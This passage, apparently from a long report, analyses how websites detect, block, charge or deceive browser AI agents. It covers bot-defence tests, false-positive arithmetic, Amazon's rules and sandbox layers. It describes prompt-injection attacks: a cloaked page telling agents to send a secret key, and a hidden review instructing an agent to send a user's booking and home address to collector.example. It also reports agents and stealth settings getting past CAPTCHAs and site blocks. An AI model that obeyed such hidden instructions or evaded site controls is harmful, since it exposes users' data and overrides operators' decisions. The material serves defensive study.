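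The experiment also assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent, and it included no humans or bots that follow a fixed script. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) included all three in an experiment on a copy of a shopping site. People produced the most varied combinations of events, scripted bots were generally more repetitive, and agents were often in between. One simple classifier mislabelled 47 scripted-bot visits as agent visits, and another mislabelled 46. Some of the bots used the same browser-control tools as the agents, so network fingerprints didn't help to tell those bots from agents.

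### What the model's name adds

Knowing the model would add little if the railway already knew the product. Anyone can run an open model, and many companies build products on GPT-5.4, so the railway can't tell from the model alone who is responsible for a visit. Knowing the model might help it diagnose a fault, for example if agents with one model kept choosing the wrong date. Some products use a single known model, so the railway could identify the model from the product. Knowing the model adds most when users can choose it or a provider changes it without notice.

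An attacker has more to gain from identifying the model, because models differ in which prompt injections work on them, and a hostile site could choose one that had worked on that model before. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe a second possible attack, in which a site gives an expensive model confusing pages that make it reason at length at the user's expense. They did not carry out either attack. An attacker would also have to recognise the harness and watch long enough to identify the model. But a page that attacked only one model would be hard to expose, because an auditor who visited it with a different model would see nothing wrong.

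## How well do the defences in use work, and how often would they be wrong?

Most site operators rely on ready-made defences to tell people from software, rather than training their own classifiers. Tests published in 2026 show that several browser agents get past the common defences in their ordinary settings. Those tests included few people or none, so it is much less clear how often the same defences turn people away.

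### What a site can install

The simplest defence is a user-agent filter, a rule on the site's server that refuses any request whose user-agent string contains a listed name, such as GPTBot. It stops crawlers that identify themselves, but not a browser agent that sends the same string as Chrome.

Operators who make exceptions for well-known names risk admitting impostors. For *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent requests with ChatGPT-User's user-agent string to 698,214 websites. Of these, 79.7% let the request in and 17.8% blocked it, although sites could have detected the fake by checking its IP address against those OpenAI publishes. The test doesn't quite show, as DataDome concludes, that nearly 80% of websites cannot tell a genuine agent from an impostor, because a site that admits everyone would also have let the request in. Nor does a block show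 that a site recognised the impostor, since a site that refuses ChatGPT-User by name would have stopped the real one too.

A CAPTCHA gives the visitor a puzzle. With hCaptcha, for example, visitors have to recognise objects in images. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 usually starts with a box to tick and shows a grid of images only if its background checks are inconclusive.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3 collects signals about the browser and the visitor's behaviour and gives the site a score between 0 and 1, without showing the visitor a puzzle. Visitors who seem human get higher scores. The default threshold is 0.5, but each site chooses its own threshold and what to do with visitors who fall below it.

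Proof-of-work, which the free program Anubis uses, makes the visitor's browser complete a calculation before it receives the page. The calculation takes little computation for one visitor, but a crawler that requests a million pages may have to repeat it many times. Proof-of-work is a poor defence against browser agents because it does not distinguish people from software. An agent that visits a railway's website to buy one ticket has to do no more computation than a person's browser would.

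In May 2026, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare's services, according to a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite. Cloudflare's defences include Turnstile, an alternative to CAPTCHAs that checks the browser in the background, with or without a visible box. Bot Fight Mode gives suspicious visitors a calculation that takes a lot of computing power, and Block AI Bots refuses AI crawlers that Cloudflare recognises.

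Cloudflare, HUMAN and DataDome sell bot management services that combine many of these methods. The services use fixed rules, machine learning, challenges and traps to decide whether to admit, challenge or block each visitor. They can draw on the same connection data, browser attributes and behaviour that researchers have used to recognise agents. The three academic tests described below did not include the full paid services, so they cannot show how well those services recognise browser agents.

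*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four of the standard products and found at least one on 35,786 of them, or about 10%. Of those sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% reCAPTCHA v2, 5% Turnstile and 3% hCaptcha. The true numbers are probably higher, because operators often put these checks on sign-in and payment pages, which the search did not cover.

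### Which agents got in

Fayolle and colleagues put nine copies of their test site behind different defences and sent each agent to all of them. An agent passed if it reached the page and submitted the form. The user-agent filter and robots.txt stopped none of the agents, so they are not in the table. "Cloudflare blocking" means Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots together.

| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo CAPTCHA | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare blocking |
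|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Download scripts | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Passed |
| Script-controlled browsers | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Passed |
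| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| Browser Use, local or cloud | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use, stealth | Stopped | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Stopped |
| Skyvern | Stopped | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Stopped | Passed | Passed | Stopped |
| Crawl4AI, two stealth settings | Stopped | Stopped | Passed | One stopped | Passed |

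Two local agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence tested. Anubis stopped only the download scripts, which cannot run the calculation it requires.

The Prosopo CAPTCHA stopped the most agents. Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 found the right part of the puzzle but failed to click it. OpenClaw passed with the same model, so the result depends on the agent's software as well as its model. A software update could therefore let a stopped agent pass the same CAPTCHA.

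In its ordinary settings, Turnstile stopped only one agent, ChatGPT Agent. It never refused the agent, but the page stayed on the verification step until the agent gave up or tried something else. The researchers suspect that unusual request headers were the cause. Turnstile stopped ChatGPT Agent even though the agent signs its requests and Cloudflare, which makes Turnstile, lists it as a verified bot. Turnstile checks whether a browser looks normal, not whether a known company is running it, so an operator who wants to admit signed agents may need a separate rule for them.

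Cloudflare's blocking let in download scripts that openly identified themselves. Fayolle and colleagues checked that the blocking was running and found that it applied only to traffic from known data centres, while their scripts ran on a university network. A local agent on a home connection would presumably avoid the block for the same reason.

The researchers also tested two combinations of defences, which stopped most of the automated visitors, but combining the defences added little. The first combination consisted of robots.txt, the user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis, and it stopped exactly the visitors that Prosopo had stopped or delayed by itself. The second replaced Prosopo and Anubis with Turnstile and Cloudflare's blocking. Apart from a version of Browser Use, it stopped only visitors that one of its parts had already stopped. None of these defences caught OpenClaw.

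### A second test, with some different answers

Ousat and colleagues published a later test in July 2026. They asked agents to log in to pages behind hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, with 20 attempts at each, and checked every result by hand.

The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern often solved hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles, and both companies document their own systems for solving them. Agents without such a system tended to find the puzzle but fail it, and no agent solved some of the harder hCaptcha puzzles. Manus failed all 20 attempts at every defence. Comet declined to fill in the login forms because it treated the task as an attempt to bypass authentication, so it was stopped by its provider's policy rather than by a defence.

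Turnstile again let several agents through, including Browser Use's cloud version. But reCAPTCHA v3 was much stricter than in Fayolle and colleagues' earlier test, where even script-controlled browsers passed. This time, only NanoBrowser, an extension that runs in a person's own Chrome, passed it consistently.

The results may differ because the studies used different sites and networks. A reCAPTCHA v3 score depends partly on past traffic, and Ousat and colleagues had kept their pages online for more than eight months so that the scoring could settle. Fayolle and colleagues used newer sites and made their local visits from networks with a good reputation. Google does not disclose how it calculates the score, and the score can change over time and from site to site. A railway that installed reCAPTCHA v3 could not assume that it would get either result on its own pages.

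Small samples add to the uncertainty. An agent that fails all 20 of its attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, because an agent with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. That rate may not matter to an operator who wants to keep out occasional visitors, but for one facing thousands of attempts it would mean that the defence had failed.

Ousat and colleagues also tested seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for automated visitors. On reCAPTCHA v2, every service returned an accepted answer in all 100 trials. On reCAPTCHA v3, which gives visitors no puzzle to send to a service, they succeeded 23% of the time on average. A solved puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the visitor is a person. A CAPTCHA may block a customer's agent but admit a scraper whose owner pays for solutions.

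### Blocking a fetcher does not block the agent

Wang and colleagues tested whether the AI bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan block browser agents. They switched on Block AI Bots and AI Crawl Control, which lets site operators refuse particular AI crawlers and assistants, and gave seven agents the same three tasks as in their main experiment.

| Agent | Rule that Cloudflare applied | Did the agent finish its tasks? |
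|---|---|---|
| Manus | Manus Bot | No |
| ChatGPT Agent | ChatGPT-User | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | ClaudeBot | Yes |
| Comet | Perplexity-User | Yes |
| Atlas, Browser Use, Skyvern | None | Yes |

Cloudflare blocked some requests associated with three of the agents, but this did not stop the agents. Claude for Chrome and Comet worked in local browsers, and their providers' servers also sent requests to the site. Cloudflare identified the server requests as ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User and blocked them, but the agents did not need those requests for their tasks.

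Suppose the railway blocks Perplexity-User, and a customer asks Comet to buy a ticket. Any request from Perplexity's servers under that name fails. Comet's own requests come from the customer's home with Chrome's user-agent string, so they do not match the rule. The operator will see in the log that the railway blocked Perplexity and may conclude that the agent failed, even though it bought the ticket.

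Cloudflare's directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare recognised it because it identified itself. If so, the only agent these controls stopped was one that had identified itself. A provider that expects sites to use such controls has a reason not to identify its agent.

Cloudflare's score of one out of seven looks worse than it is, because the two controls tested are mainly for crawlers and page fetchers, and they worked on those. Wang and colleagues contrast the score with their own classifier's, but they had trained the classifier on the same agents. It could also use behaviour recorded during the whole visit, whereas Cloudflare's free controls had to allow or block a request before it was answered.

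### When most flagged visitors are people

A detector that recognises nearly every agent can still be wrong about many of the visitors it flags. People greatly outnumber agents on most sites, so even a small error rate among people means many are wrongly flagged as agents.

Suppose the railway receives 1,000,000 visits, 2% from agents and the rest from people. Its detector flags 99% of agents, a rate known as its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 1% of people as agents, and these errors are called false positives.

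- There are 20,000 agent visits, and the detector flags 19,800 of them.
- There are 980,000 human visits, and the detector flags 9,800 of them.
- In total it flags 29,600 visits, of which 9,800, or 33%, are by people.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector flags only 980 human visits, and the wrong share of its flags drops to about 5%. In general, if *a* is the share of visits that come from agents, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

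wrong share of flags = f × (1 − a) ÷ [f × (1 − a) + s × a]

When the false-positive rate is about the same as the share of visitors that are agents, about half of the flags are wrong. Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly change this. A railway choosing between two detectors should therefore give most weight to their false-positive rates, which vendors would have to measure on people similar to the railway's customers.

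A site also needs to know what share of its visitors are agents. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that AI agents and browsers with built-in agents produced 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic measured among the company's customers in December 2025. The rest came from training crawlers and from scrapers that collect current information for AI products.

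HUMAN's report gives agentic traffic as 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, not of all traffic. However, MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* reports the company's chief executive as saying that about 2% of the online traffic it observed was agentic. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" has passed a threshold because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That figure includes every kind of bot, so it does not show how much traffic comes from browser agents.

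Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots made up 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025. If agents were 1.7% of that, they were about 0.15% of the total, or 1,500 visits in a million. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the two companies observe different websites and count differently. The table shows how much agents' share of traffic matters, again assuming a sensitivity of 99% and that people make all the other visits.

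| Share of visits from agents | Wrong flags at 1% false positives | Wrong flags at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 2% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.15% | 87% | 40% |

Agents' share of traffic also differs between sites and changes over time. In HUMAN Security's data, retail sites received 46.6% of agent traffic, travel and hospitality 19.2% and financial services only 0.23%. Akamai reports that agent traffic fell in nearly every industry after the Cyber Week sales of 2025. A larger share of a detector's flags could therefore have been wrong in January than during the sales, even if its accuracy had not changed.

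These measurements could also be too low, because HUMAN Security can count only the agents it recognises. When it mistakes a local agent for a person, the measured share falls, and an operator cannot use the same detector to find out by how much.

### Who is likely to be misjudged

The experiments by Fayolle and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used researchers and students, who are unusually easy to recognise. Neither measured how often a detector would flag people who use a computer in a less common way, but the signals that detectors rely on suggest who is most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

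People who use assistive technology may produce some of the same events as agents. Those who navigate with a keyboard, a switch or a screen reader may leave no pointer path, and dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once, which can look like pasted text. Visual CAPTCHAs are a more direct problem for blind visitors, who cannot see them. Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier research that raised privacy and accessibility concerns about CAPTCHAs that work in the background.

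People who protect their privacy remove some of the evidence that would make them look like ordinary visitors. Google's reCAPTCHA uses cookies and the device's history, so it has less information about a person who regularly deletes cookies. A browser that hides its real screen size or time zone can create the same kind of contradiction as an agent's stealth setting. Many VPNs connect from data centres, which Cloudflare's blocking treats as suspicious. Anubis requires JavaScript, so a person who has switched it off cannot open the sites Anubis protects.

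Visitors who share an IP address can be penalised for each other's behaviour. Thousands of students or mobile customers may share a few addresses, and one scraper among them can damage those addresses' reputation. Households whose connections carry traffic for a residential proxy face the same risk and may not know about the proxy.

An average false-positive rate doesn't show how unevenly these mistakes are spread among customers. Their causes usually persist. Someone who uses a screen reader today will use it tomorrow, so the detector may flag the same small group on almost every visit, while nearly everybody else is never flagged. If mistakes were instead independent from visit to visit, a 1% rate would give a customer who visited the railway's site 20 times a year an 18% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring two signs of automation before flagging a visitor would not necessarily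 protect customers who are flagged repeatedly, because someone with a VPN and a privacy-protecting browser may show both.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the site does next. A person who has to tick a box loses a few seconds, whereas a person whose payment the railway refuses may miss the train. On a government website, a wrong refusal could delay a benefit or a visa. Ousat and colleagues note that puzzles measurably drive users away, which is one reason vendors moved to background checks. But a puzzle gives a wrongly suspected person a chance to continue. With a background score, the visitor may never learn that there was a score or why the site stopped working.

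### What laboratory accuracy leaves out

None of the experiments was large enough to establish a low false-positive rate. Fayolle and colleagues made 40 human visits without being stopped, but that would not be surprising even if the true rate were 7%. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes on its test data, which contained roughly 110 human sessions. The true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, and the evidence is weaker because the same students recorded repeated sessions. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 visits by different people without an error. As the railway's example shows, the difference between 1% and 0.1% can decide whether a detector is usable.

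The sensitivity measured in an experiment applies only to the agents tested. Suppose a detector catches 99% of visits by known agents but only half of those by new ones, and new agents make 40% of all agent visits. It would then catch about 79% of all agent visits. The site's operator would probably not notice, because the missed visits would be recorded as human.

Software updates can cause detectors to miss agents or to flag people as agents. Most of the commercial agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment kept much the same fingerprints throughout, but ChatGPT Agent produced several, probably because OpenAI changed its systems. When Chrome releases a new version, millions of customers' browsers can acquire attributes that were absent from a detector's training data, and some detectors may treat those attributes as suspicious until their makers update them. Operators therefore need to measure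 both error rates again after updates, which is difficult without visitors whose identity they already know.

When a person and an agent share a visit, a single label for the whole visit would be wrong. Castle points out that a visit can begin with a person and pass to an agent in the same browser, with the same fingerprint. HUMAN Security's researchers list such mixed visits among the features that make agents useful to fraudsters. The experiments did not include any mixed visits.

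A page can sometimes detect when a user hands control to an agent. Castle found that when Comet's agent took control, the browser added a "Stop Comet Assistant" button to the page, which a script on the site could detect. Perplexity could remove or rename that button in any update, and other local agents may leave no equivalent sign.

Mixed visits may be common on the railway's website. A customer could search for trains, let an agent compare fares and fill in the passenger details, and then check the booking and pay. Google's auto browse is designed to stop before a purchase, so a detector on the payment page might record only the customer's actions. If the railway wants to treat agents differently from people, it has to decide which step matters and check the visitor then.

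## What can a site do once it recognises an agent?

A site that recognises a browser agent can admit it like any customer or block it. It can also slow the agent down, charge for access, ask the agent's user to confirm a purchase, keep the agent off certain pages, or send it to an interface built for software. Most of these options already exist as products or published policies, although companies designed some of them for crawlers.

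### Cloudflare's settings for agents

In July 2026 Cloudflare gave all its customers separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. For each category, a site operator can allow the visitors, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages that display ads (Cloudflare, 2026). The agent category includes both page fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, and browser agents, such as Claude operating Chrome (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*).

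Cloudflare made blocking agents on pages with ads the default for new domains on 15 September. The same default applies to existing free customers who had not changed their settings, according to Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*. It also applies to sites that had used Cloudflare's older blocking switch, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows that the site's owner meant a person to see the page.

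Under this default, an agent could still buy a ticket on the railway's booking pages if they carry no ads, but Cloudflare would block it from comparing fares in an ad-funded travel magazine first. Sites can use robots.txt to ask companies not to train on their pages, but for agents there is "only a block", according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*.

These settings affect only the agents that Cloudflare recognises, and putting agents in a named category does not make a local agent such as Claude for Chrome easier to detect.

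A site can also admit an agent on conditions. Cloudflare is testing a robots.txt signal for stating how visitors may use a site's content. Its strictest level, "immediate", lets a visitor interact with a page but not store or reuse anything, which would be enough for buying a ticket. The signal is only a request, but Lee and Becker warn that a bot that abuses it will lose its "Verified" status. Until July, a bot with that status got in by default, but now the site must also allow the bot's category.

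### Slowing, charging and asking for a person

Firewalls can limit how many requests a visitor makes in a given time, as Wang and colleagues note. This is a general feature of firewalls, not a particular site's published policy for browser agents. Such limits work well against a crawler that requests thousands of pages, but an agent that buys one ticket may never reach a limit set high enough for human customers.

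The main example of charging is Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which is aimed at crawlers. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that Cloudflare announced a new version alongside the new settings. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains that publishers will earn money based on how often AI companies use their work, because one crawl can supply a thousand answers. A browser agent usually reads a page for one user, so a fee per visit would suit it better.

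In July 2025 Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, began stating in its shops' robots.txt files that "checkouts are for humans" and prohibiting any purchase without a final human review, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases*. The policy directs developers who want to build purchasing into their own products to a separate interface, Shopify's official checkout kit. An agent that stops before payment, as Google designed auto browse to do, would meet the review requirement.

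Shopify's statement in robots.txt does not stop an agent that never reads it, and most browser agents have no reason to open the file. Ilya Grigorik of Shopify said that the change "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents", according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents*. To enforce the review, a shop would have to add a step that an agent could not complete alone, such as entering a code sent to the customer's phone.

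### Amazon's rules

Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and reserves the right to refuse them. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), an agent must put "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing or complete CAPTCHAs, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a person. It must stay away if Amazon tells it to, and Amazon may limit any agent "at our sole discretion".

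The clause was still in the terms on 11 August 2026, according to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents. ConductAtlas listed no comparable clause among the 352 platforms it compares. Amazon has also announced similar requirements for agents its sellers use, in a notice on its seller forum.

An agent that follows these rules gives Amazon an easy way to block it and gets no promise of access in return.

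### A page only agents can see

A site that recognises agents can also deceive them through cloaking, which means showing different visitors different versions of a page without telling them. Scammers have long used cloaking to show a harmless page to security scanners and a fraudulent one to people. A site can target agents by showing the harmless page to both people and scanners, and a page containing a prompt injection to the agent. If the agent also completes its original task, its user has no reason to suspect anything.

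In September 2025 Shaked Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, described a small test of this attack in *A Whole New World*. He built an internal website that used a script to check whether each visitor was an agent. The site showed people a page of technical documentation, but told agents to prove their identity first, using a secret key stored on the user's machine. He ran the test with Cursor, a programming tool, using one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He reports that the attack "succeeded in all cases", but doesn't say how many times he tried it.

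The test shows that an agent can obey a page its user never sees, but not how often commercial browser agents would do so. Cursor could reach the secret because it can run commands on the user's computer, whereas many browser agents can only operate web pages. Zychlinski also used only one site, which he controlled, and he gives no error rate for the script that recognised agents. Newer models have since replaced the ones he used, and the test cannot show how well they would resist such a page.

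Zychlinski suggests that agents randomise their user-agent strings, screen sizes and other attributes to blend in with people. This would make them harder to attack, but harder for honest sites to recognise. It may not work, because settings meant to hide automation often made agents easier to spot in the experiment by Fayolle and colleagues. Zychlinski also proposes a defence that would not hide real agents from honest sites. Security companies could send out decoys that look like real agents, ignore any instructions they find, and raise an alarm when a site asks for something it should not have.

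Sites can use the same technique against agents they do not want. They can leave valuable content out of the version that agents receive, or plant a link that people would not see and record who follows it. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky presented a set of such defences, called CHeaT (for "cloak, honey, trap"), at a security conference in August 2025. Zychlinski distinguishes CHeaT, which is meant to attack the agent, from his own proposal, which is meant to protect the agent.

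Deception is easier to justify against a password thief than against a customer's shopping agent. If a railway shows agents false fares to frustrate a competitor's scraper, a customer's agent may report those fares to the customer. Anyone mistaken for an agent will see them too. People who use screen readers may also encounter hidden links meant to catch agents. If the site openly refuses the agent instead, the customer at least knows that something has gone wrong and can buy the ticket without it.

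### Why providers keep quiet

After Amazon demanded that Perplexity's Comet browser stop shopping on its site, Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice" and defended people's freedom to pick their own assistants (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). One could add that password managers and screen readers also work on web pages for their users without announcing themselves.

Amazon prefers to compare Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with the restaurants and airlines they buy from. That comparison fits poorly because a travel agency is a separate business, whereas Comet acts inside the customer's own browser and account. The comparison to a screen reader also fits poorly, because a screen reader does not choose what to buy. The customer's permission is a reason to let an agent shop, but not to let it hide its identity, since the customer can as easily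 authorise an agent that identifies itself.

The better argument for agents hiding their identity is that sites block those that declare themselves, and the evidence supports this. Amazon repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet, so it would probably have blocked Comet if the agent had clearly identified itself. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free controls stopped only Manus, apparently because it had identified itself.

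Lee and Becker write that honesty should earn a bot "more access, not less". An honest bot does get more access than an unverified bot that Cloudflare detects, which Cloudflare still blocks by default. But on pages with ads, the default also blocks an agent that has proved who runs it, while an undeclared local agent may be mistaken for its user.

There is much less evidence that declared agents get worse terms. In The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars*, experts predicted that platforms could admit agents and then adjust prices to counter their bargain hunting, or allow only the platform's own agents. Amazon has a motive, since it sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025 and agents may ignore sponsored listings.

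### What site operators would gain

**Fraud control.** Disclosure could help a site avoid mistaking legitimate agents for criminal ones, though it cannot directly expose criminals, because they will not label their agents. An agent that signs in to a customer's account from a data centre can look like a thief with a stolen password, and a verified declaration would give the site another explanation.

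Kaba (2025), Amazon's lawyer, adds in his letter *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Comet's disguise makes it harder for Amazon to manage security risks. He cites reports of prompt injection against Comet and terms that let Perplexity collect passwords and payment details. PPC Land reports that customers' credentials stay on their own devices. These accounts could both be accurate, since a company's terms may allow more than its product does. Even if Comet labelled its requests, the label would not show Amazon how Perplexity handles passwords.

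The capacity argument is weak for an agent that buys one ticket, because the agent loads roughly the same pages as its user would have. It is stronger if agents check fares every few minutes, which few people would do by hand. Even then, the railway can limit requests from each account or address without knowing whether software sent them.

A site that recognises agents can keep **accurate statistics** about its human visitors. An operator who counts agents as people may redesign a page based on visits that no person made, and advertisers may pay for ads that no person saw. Agents still make a small share of visits, so the average error is small, though it will be larger for shops. If an agent declared that it was automated, the site could count it correctly without knowing its user or provider.

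**Accountability.** When an agent uses a customer's account, the site already knows whom to hold responsible. Amazon's terms, for example, make customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. But customers can't fix a faulty agent. If a hundred customers' agents book the wrong date on a railway's site, the railway needs to know that they are all the same product to recognise that the mistakes are related.

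An account can also belong to someone other than the buyer. Kaba alleges that in 2024 Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, which could make returns difficult. Amazon could see who held those accounts but not which customers the orders were for.

Kaba also complains that Comet makes shopping on Amazon worse. For example, it does not offer to add a product to a delivery that is already being prepared. Customers may well want this option, but they can judge whether the convenience of an agent is worth losing it. Disclosure would help Amazon and Perplexity fix the problem, provided Amazon wanted the agent to work.

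### How much hiding protects an agent

By Kaba's account, Amazon recognised Comet in early August 2025 although Comet presented itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent. When Perplexity refused, Amazon introduced a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. This is one side's account of a dispute that later went to court. If it is accurate, hiding kept Comet working even after Amazon had recognised it, though it took effort from both companies.

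A smaller shop that relies on ready-made defences might not be able to do what Amazon did. So for now, hiding works best against such sites, and it works better for local agents than for cloud agents.

Hiding protects an agent less from a hostile site than from a shop that blocks agents. The shop has to avoid turning away people, but an attacker loses little by missing most agents, so it can wait for a visitor whose fingerprint clearly matches one known agent and show everyone else the harmless page.

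An agent that declares itself is easier to attack this way, because the attacker no longer needs to fingerprint it. The added risk is small for an agent that is already easy to detect, and larger for a local agent that looks like its user until it starts to type. But a provider that relies on hiding for security has to keep its agent hidden from every hostile site, including those that have studied its product.

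### Narrower kinds of disclosure

An agent could read pages without identifying itself and declare that it is an agent only before a consequential action, such as paying, posting a message or changing an account. The user has often signed in by then, so the declaration gives up little privacy. Cloudflare has a category, "Transact", for bots that check out on behalf of users. Amazon's rule that agents must answer truthfully when asked suggests a simple method, in which a site asks on its payment page whether software is about to submit the payment. This would give the railway the information it needs about purchases, but it wouldn't help the travel magazine, which has no checkout, find out who reads its ads.

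Agents could also declare that they are automated, and who operates them, without naming the user. Lee and Becker propose this for agents that run on shared platforms. The platform would add the operator's name, such as "openai", to an existing header, and any trusted intermediaries would pass it on with the request. As with signed requests, this would protect the privacy of a large provider's customers but not that of a programmer who runs a personal agent. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not suit people who would be at risk if they were identifiable, and suggest exploring ways to limit request rates that preserve privacy.

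Neither proposal removes an agent's main reason for hiding, which is that a site may block it if it declares itself. A rule against unequal treatment could address this by requiring a site to offer a declared agent the same pages and prices as the agent's user, unless the site had a specific reason not to, such as fraud or overload. The rule would prohibit Amazon's "sole discretion". It would also prohibit Cloudflare's default for pages with ads, unless lost advertising income counted as a reason. It would be hard to deny that exception to a magazine that depends on ads, but it would then also be hard to deny it to a shop that sells sponsored listings.

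Somebody would also have to check that sites complied. The obvious test is to send a declared agent and an apparently human visitor to the same page and compare the prices they are shown. If the second visitor is also software, the inspector would need an exemption from the rule that agents must identify themselves.

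## What does a sandbox contain, and can a site see it?

A website can refuse or deceive an agent, but the provider and the user, by choosing where the agent runs, determine which other accounts and files it can reach. Their choice matters because any agent may fall for a prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, note that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection inside the model is impossible. A sandbox limits the damage a misled model can do, but doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

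### The layers

People use "sandbox" for several kinds of barrier, and products combine them differently. The table also includes user confirmation, which is not strictly a sandbox but usually accompanies one.

| Layer | What it blocks | What passes through |
|---|---|---|
| The browser's process sandbox | Code on a web page that tries to read the user's files or start programs | Anything the agent does itself, because the agent is not code on a page |
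| Same-origin policy | A script on one site that tries to read another site's pages or cookies | Data that the agent reads on one site and types into another |
| Separate browser profile | Use of the logins, cookies and history in the user's main profile | Whatever the user tells the agent, and any account the user signs in to in the new profile |
| Container or virtual machine | Access to the files, programs and browser on the user's machine | Web traffic, unless another layer restricts it |
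| List of permitted addresses | Connections to all other addresses | Orders, posts and messages on permitted sites |
| Confirmation | Consequential actions that the user rejects | Actions that the user approves without checking, or that the software does not recognise as consequential |

Browsers have had the same-origin policy since 1995. An origin is the combination of protocol, site name and port in a page's address, so even the http and https versions of one page have different origins. The policy restricts scripts but lets a user copy a booking number from one tab to another, on the assumption that the user meant to. The same assumption applies when an agent copies the number. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) finds this assumption in other browser protections too. Browsers allow pop-ups only after a user's action, require the user's permission before a site can use the camera, and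 show the site's origin in the address bar. These protections assume that a person performs each action and sees each page.

The process sandbox also needs regular security updates. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), many browsers with built-in agents run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker who hijacks the agent could send it to a page that attacks the browser itself.

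A separate profile is the simplest way to keep an agent away from the user's accounts. Brave, a privacy-focused browser, creates a new profile when a user turns on its AI browsing feature. Atlas had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. But the agent then can't use the user's signed-in sessions, and access to those is much of the appeal of a local agent.

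A container isolates a group of programs but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of. Both protect the user's files, but neither necessarily restricts which websites the agent can visit.

Limiting an agent to permitted addresses requires a list of them, which is easy to write for a company that uses an agent on three internal websites and hard for a person who wants to compare prices at unfamiliar shops. Google has software build the list for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one set of origins that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content has to approve each addition. Chrome first used a simpler version with a single set. Trail of Bits proposes a stricter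 rule, under which an agent that has read pages from one origin may contact only that origin, and an agent that has read pages from two may contact none. This would stop many leaks, but an agent that had compared two shops could not order from either.

How well confirmation prompts work depends on how closely the user reads them. Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password, and it "will try to pause" before purchases and messages, in Parker's words. Brave decided not to ask for permission on each site because, in its experience, repeated prompts train people to ignore them. It asks only when a second model flags an action as risky.

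### One hidden instruction in three environments

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a suitcase for no more than 80 euros. A customer review on one product page contains instructions that people can't see, directing the agent to look up the user's latest travel booking in their email and send it, with their home address, to collector.example. Assume the agent obeys.

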